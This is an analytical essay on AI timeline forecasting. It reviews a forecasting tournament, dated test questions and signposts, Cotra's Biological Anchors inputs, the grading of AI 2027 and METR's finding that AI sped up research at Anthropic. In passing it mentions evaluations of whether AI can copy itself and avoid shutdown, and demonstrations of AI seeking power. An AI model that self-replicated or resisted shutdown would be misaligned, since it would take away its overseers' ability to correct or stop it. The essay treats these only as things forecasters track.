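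The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

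The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but these were not strong tests either.

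Part of the reason is that the groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

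A dispute about whether automated researchers will arrive in 2027 or 2030 should be easier to narrow, because relevant evidence appears every few months. METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts within weeks. People who disagree about timelines should still agree on several questions and not expect any one of them to settle the dispute.

### Writing a question that can fail

A test question needs a date, a measure and a rule for deciding the answer. McCaslin and colleagues drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the rule would give the wrong answer. They also adjusted thresholds that made either answer too likely, because a question with an obvious answer has little value.

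The online essay *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* shows how easily a test can go wrong. It improves on most arguments about timelines by proposing dated bets, which a reader turned into prediction markets. One bet treats a fourfold drop in the time needed for training runs of the same size as strong evidence that software is speeding up progress by itself. But another reader pointed out that a company could get the same drop by using more chips at once.

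Another bet concerns yearly revenue per H100, which the essay puts at roughly $10,000. More than $100,000 by the end of 2027 would support short timelines, and a figure close to today's would support long ones, but both sides could cite a result of $40,000 as support. The essay's rule for combining answers has a worse problem, because three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones produce contradictory medians. Under the rule, optimistic answers to three of the five questions put the median in 2026–2029, while pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040.

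### Signposts and triggers

Planners use a related method, Assumption-Based Planning, to decide in advance what to watch. RAND developed it mainly for the US Army, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the observation behind the method, which is that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

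Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps. Planners list their assumptions, pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and choose signposts for them. They then plan shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if plausible events could break it within the period of the plan. The training company Mind Tools gives reliance on a specific date as an example of an assumption that could be very vulnerable.

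Sensitivity analysis identifies the assumptions that most affect a forecast. A 2027 date depends heavily on the assumption about chip supply, but that assumption is not very likely to be wrong, because most of the chips will come from existing factories. A date in the 2030s also depends heavily on chip supply, and the assumption could more easily be wrong.

A signpost is an observable sign that a vulnerable assumption may be failing. Dewar links signposts to warning times, because a sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If a government needs 18 months to hire and train AI auditors, a signpost that typically appears six months before the milestone comes a year too late.

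Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, propose two triggers for reconsidering longer timelines. The first is AI completing several-week software projects without human help. The second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If the 50% time horizon keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach two working weeks in about March 2027. It is unclear whether that would meet the first trigger, because they don't give a success rate or say how messy the projects must be. The second trigger needs a rule for measuring how much of the research AI has automated, because AI could do most of the tasks while people still spent most of their time on the few it couldn't do.

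Both triggers could only move a forecast earlier. That makes sense for a government worried about being caught unprepared, but a forecaster also needs signs that would move it later. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones.

### Five test questions

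The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a suggestion by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of questions as early signs of which future is emerging. The table below lists such a cluster for a forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive around 2030. Most of the answers would come too late to help test a 2027 forecast.

The question about AI doing research deserves the most effort. Estimates of how much AI already helps researchers vary widely and have a large effect on the forecast date, and a well-designed study could narrow their range within months. None of the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its employee standard on any task, so a change by the end of 2027 would be easy to recognise.

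The thresholds for chip sales and time horizons are close to current trends, so either answer is plausible. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. Anyone who finds that convincing should expect a yes on hardware, so a no should change their forecast more than a yes would.

Before using the table, a forecaster should write down the chance of each answer and the new forecast it would lead to. The answers will be correlated, since weak chip sales could also slow the growth in time horizons, so two "no" answers shouldn't count as two separate delays. A question is void if Epoch AI or METR stops publishing the figures needed to answer it, because missing figures would otherwise count as evidence of slow progress.

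| Assumption | Question | Resolves | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Does Epoch AI's median estimate put AI chip sales in the second quarter of 2027 at 16 million H100e or more? | 31 December 2027 | Slightly earlier | Later |
| Scaling | Has METR published a 50% time horizon of at least one working month (167 hours) for any model? | 30 September 2027 | Earlier | Later |
| Talent | Has any model met Epoch AI's employee standard on at least half of the research tasks in one of its test rounds? | 31 December 2027 | Earlier | Later |
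| Coordination | Do Epoch AI's median estimates give one developer at least 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2027? | 30 June 2028 | Earlier | Later |
| Policy | Is a law or agreement in force that will at least halve the leading company's compute for capability research for six months or more? | 31 December 2027 | Later overall, but no change to a forecast that assumes no slowdown | Slightly earlier overall, but no change to a forecast that assumes no slowdown |

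## How broken-down forecasts have fared

Checking and repairing the parts of a forecast is worthwhile only if forecasts made of parts tend to be more accurate than single guesses. The evidence on this comes from experiments with questions whose answers researchers could look up, and from a few AI forecasts old enough to compare with what happened.

### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, and the other estimated the parts of each quantity, which the researchers then combined. For example, someone who doesn't know how many tyres a country's drivers replace each year may know that it has 60 million people and one car for every two of them, and that a set of four tyres lasts about four years. Those figures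 give 30 million tyres a year. The people who estimated parts were more accurate overall, and splitting helped most with subjects they knew little about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting an estimate into parts helped only with certain problems. They first reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy on the nine whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on the other six. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made people less accurate on other problems.

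Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose an estimate is the product of five parts, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7. That is much better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but worse than a direct guess that would be within a factor of two. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 32.

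People estimate extreme, uncertain numbers better in parts, and the compute needed to train a transformative AI is such a number. The experiments are weaker evidence that splitting helps with dates. A forecaster who guesses a year directly may be wrong by decades but not by a factor of a thousand, so splitting has less error to remove. The participants also estimated existing facts and did not have to predict how any of the parts would change.

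### Biological Anchors and its four inputs

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* is the best case to study because it stated its inputs separately and is six years old. Its four inputs were the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, the price of compute, and the amount a company would spend on its largest training run. The last two determined how much compute would be available each year. The forecast date was the year in which available compute would meet the falling requirement, and the median date was around 2050.

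Nobody could measure the first input, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology. One was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, nearly all of it by nematode worms. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan, since training on longer tasks takes more compute. These guesses drew much of the ridicule but had little effect on the date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible guess, based on a human brain planning hours to days ahead, gives nearly the same result.

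In 2023 Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with newer figures from Epoch AI, and most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's inputs. In this table, the forecast for physical compute is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's later figure |
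|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The two figures of 3.6 match by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson's is the growth they expected in effective compute, while Epoch AI's is the growth it found in physical compute alone.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies lengthening their training runs, so their figure for physical compute was somewhat low, and their figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. At 10.7-fold growth a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold, effective compute would be about 230 times the forecast level after five years.

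Astral Codex Ten puts the model's starting point and endpoint about twelve orders of magnitude apart. The next table shows how long it takes to grow that much at constant rates. The real models let growth rates change over time, so their dates differ.

| Inputs corrected | Effective compute, per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
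| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years of error. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Better inputs moved the forecast more than Davidson had by adding self-improvement.

### How the algorithm estimate went wrong

Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching the accuracy of the image-recognition model AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year.

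She then assumed slower progress than that, because she reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could work directly on a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. Progress would have to come indirectly, and perhaps on several problems at once. She lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold a year, or one halving every 32 months. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction.

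Those readers would have been right. Later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, but much larger savings remain at the frontier. The later estimate of 3.0-fold progress a year means that the compute needed halves every seven or eight months. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of Cotra's error came from the image-recognition figure and 30% from her adjustment to it, so using the published figure unadjusted would still have greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

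The correction is also an estimate. Kwa's simulation for METR assumed that algorithms improve fivefold a year, so the size of Cotra's error, but not its direction, depends on whose figure is right.

### Which critics challenged the right part

The blogger nostalgebraist came closest at the time. He pointed out, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. His main objection, that the forecast depended on chips getting cheaper for decades, has mattered little so far. Marius Hobbhahn, writing with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

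Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such approach has appeared, and the jump in ability around 2024, when companies trained models to reason at length before answering, was too small to count. Others count it because it let models improve with a much smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had needed. Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI would arrive before 2050 looks good under either reading, although he gave no date that could be scored in the same way.

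Supporters of *Biological Anchors* take the rerun as evidence that the structure was sound, since correcting two numbers was enough to give a reasonable date. Critics reply that the compute threshold was always guesswork. If nobody had good grounds for estimating how much compute was required, averaging several guesses wouldn't produce a well-founded estimate, and the corrected model could give a sensible date only by luck. Even Astral Codex Ten, which admires the report, says it is hard to tell whether the averaging worked as intended or was lucky.

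The reply is strong because the rerun is a very lenient test. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a threshold a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by less than three years, to roughly 2033 or 2027, and many people would have found either date just as reasonable. The result therefore can't show that Cotra's threshold was right even to within a factor of a thousand. AI also hasn't reached the milestone yet, so the 2030 date can only be checked against other people's forecasts, which it agrees with. The record supports only the narrower claims that AI has kept improving as effective compute has grown, and that the input Cotra had studied least caused the error in the original date.

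The original model gave AI an under 10% chance of arriving as early as forecasters now expect. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the published probabilities relied on the single values that Hobbhahn criticised.

### Other forecasters' inputs

To judge Cotra's inputs fairly, we have to compare them with other people's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI and other dangers. Some questions covered the same inputs, including the price of compute and the cost of the largest training run. The superforecasters expected much less spending than Cotra did, and their answers, used in her model, give a later date than hers. Her spending forecast was nearly right, so theirs was less accurate, despite their excellent records on other subjects.

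More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

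Todd's March 2025 forecast divided progress into four drivers: initial training, reinforcement learning, extra computing while a model answers, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. He expected all four to keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. Like Cotra, he was right about what would cause progress but underestimated its speed, and the abilities he predicted for the end of 2026 were too modest.

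### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade it while events were still unfolding. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project converted each quantitative prediction for 2025 into a pace, where 1 meant that reality was moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 meant half as fast. Its overall figure was about 0.65. Some of the separate results were far from that average:

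| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it then rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

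The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which prediction is tested and how horizons are measured. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the group had published by mistake. Naam used a closely related measure, based on work inside AI companies, and found that the horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real tasks and 114 times as long as Google's.

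The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Treating each prediction separately, which the group considered a worse guide, gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The choice of method changed the grade about as much as the next six months of data did.

In July the group raised its estimate to about 0.75, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. Some of the increase from 0.65 may come from changes in the grading rather than faster progress. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the largest Chinese company's compute, for lack of data, and graded public and internal uplift separately.

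A pace below 1 doesn't prove that the group's forecast was too early, either. *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post, suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, because most of the team expected things to take longer.

Kokotajlo also used the grade to make a forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He moved his August forecast one month earlier because of it. This method assumes that every part of the scenario is early or late by the same proportion. When revenue is ahead of schedule and software tests are far behind, an average pace may not describe anything that determines when AC arrives. The method also assumes that today's pace will continue. When the group allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, its February dates for the takeoff to superintelligence moved from between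 late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Three revisions and their causes

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* changed several times in under a year, and the main reason was different each time.

| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's date for full coding automation moves three to five years later | New treatment of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AC moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
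| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030 | New ways to locate AC, and the regrading of *AI 2027* |

The forecasters attributed more of the December change to replacing their model than to all the new evidence since April. If the newer model's structure is right, the older model's date would have been wrong by years even with perfect inputs.

The April change came from data. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's updated measurements and added three models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the doubling time. They also noted that Anthropic's coding tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting early automation in private as well as in public. Their medians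 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier too.

Lifland's habit of adding time for undiscovered mistakes shows how hard it is to learn from such a record. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he still thought that date was more accurate. Less than three months later, he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, a harder milestone than automating their coding. If that forecast is right, the old model, despite its flaws, was closer on the date of automated coding than either his 2030 estimate or the more careful model that replaced it.

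### The November surprise

The largest revision followed METR's estimate, from its investigation at Anthropic, that progress there had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold speedup, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, in August, they had graded AI's speedup of research as one of the measures furthest behind that schedule. The two assessments differ mostly because the August grade relied on the forecasters' own estimates of uplift.

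The August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The model simulates many possible courses of events, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs in each run. The forecasters kept the model but used only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched 1.7. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those runs was February 2027.

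A simple extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027 instead. The filtered runs give earlier dates because they usually start with better taste, about equal to that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because further automation speeds up progress in them along the way. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This excluded runs that match only the November figure, which tend to climb to it very steeply and so reach SAR soon after. The remaining runs had risen more gradually.

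Filtering is a sound way to update the inputs if the model's structure is right. But if fewer than 4% of runs reach the observed speedup, filtering leaves fewer than 400 runs out of 10,000. Those runs probably combine several unusual values, such as high initial taste and rapid improvement, and the forecasters had chosen their ranges with ordinary cases in mind. The February date therefore depends on how the model behaves under combinations they had considered very unlikely. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on those combinations and mostly gave 2027 as well, which is reassuring.

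They do depend on the speedup being real and due to AI. After METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes he began that year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the filter selected runs for matching an AI-driven speedup that didn't happen, and there is less reason to expect further acceleration.

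Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, has since returned to the frontier with its Gemini 4 models. Its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with less of it should have struggled to catch up. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

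Even if METR is right, the later stages depend heavily on one uncertain input, as *Biological Anchors* did. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, which companies can measure and train. The other is judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in practice, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the rate the project assumes for taste as a whole, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. There is very little evidence on which rate is right.

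### Which parts forecasters got right

Forecasters have done best on hardware. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and Dean's projection of the world's chips was close to later estimates, though two of its errors happened to cancel. Buyers order chips and build data centres years ahead, and companies publish much of what they spend, so forecasters know part of the answer in advance. In the *AI 2027* grading, compute was also mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest single training run, which the graders thought had hardly grown since GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

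The worst errors have been in estimates of how much progress comes from better methods and how much AI helps to find them. Companies keep both figures secret, and neither has a single natural unit. These errors made Cotra's forecast too late. The model behind *AI 2027* used too high an estimate of AI's help, which made its forecast too early by the group's later reckoning. The November evidence suggests that the replacement model overcorrected. No simple rule, such as always adding two years, would have corrected all three forecasts.

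The smaller errors in *Biological Anchors* also all made the forecast later, so none of them offset the large one. Independent errors would usually fall in both directions. Cotra left out one driver of growth and assumed less of another than her source reported, and both choices can feel prudent when the result is already surprising. A forecaster who makes every input a little more cautious ends up far too cautious overall, because the adjustments multiply. Averaging many people's forecasts wouldn't have helped much if, as Todd found, most of them shared the same bias.

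Cotra has changed her forecast a great deal. She had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and after METR's report she wrote that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November updates were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, but he worries that some people are now overreacting. Small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the forecast date a long way, and the observations used to estimate that rate are noisy.

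Politics and public opinion have been harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. Its early-2026 chapter on coding automation was accurate, but the next chapter wrongly predicted that China would pool its AI projects by the middle of the year. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

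Nardo expects politics and the economy to have a growing influence on AI's course. If that is right, a good record of predicting benchmarks and compute supports a forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down, but is much less useful for judging whether that assumption will hold.
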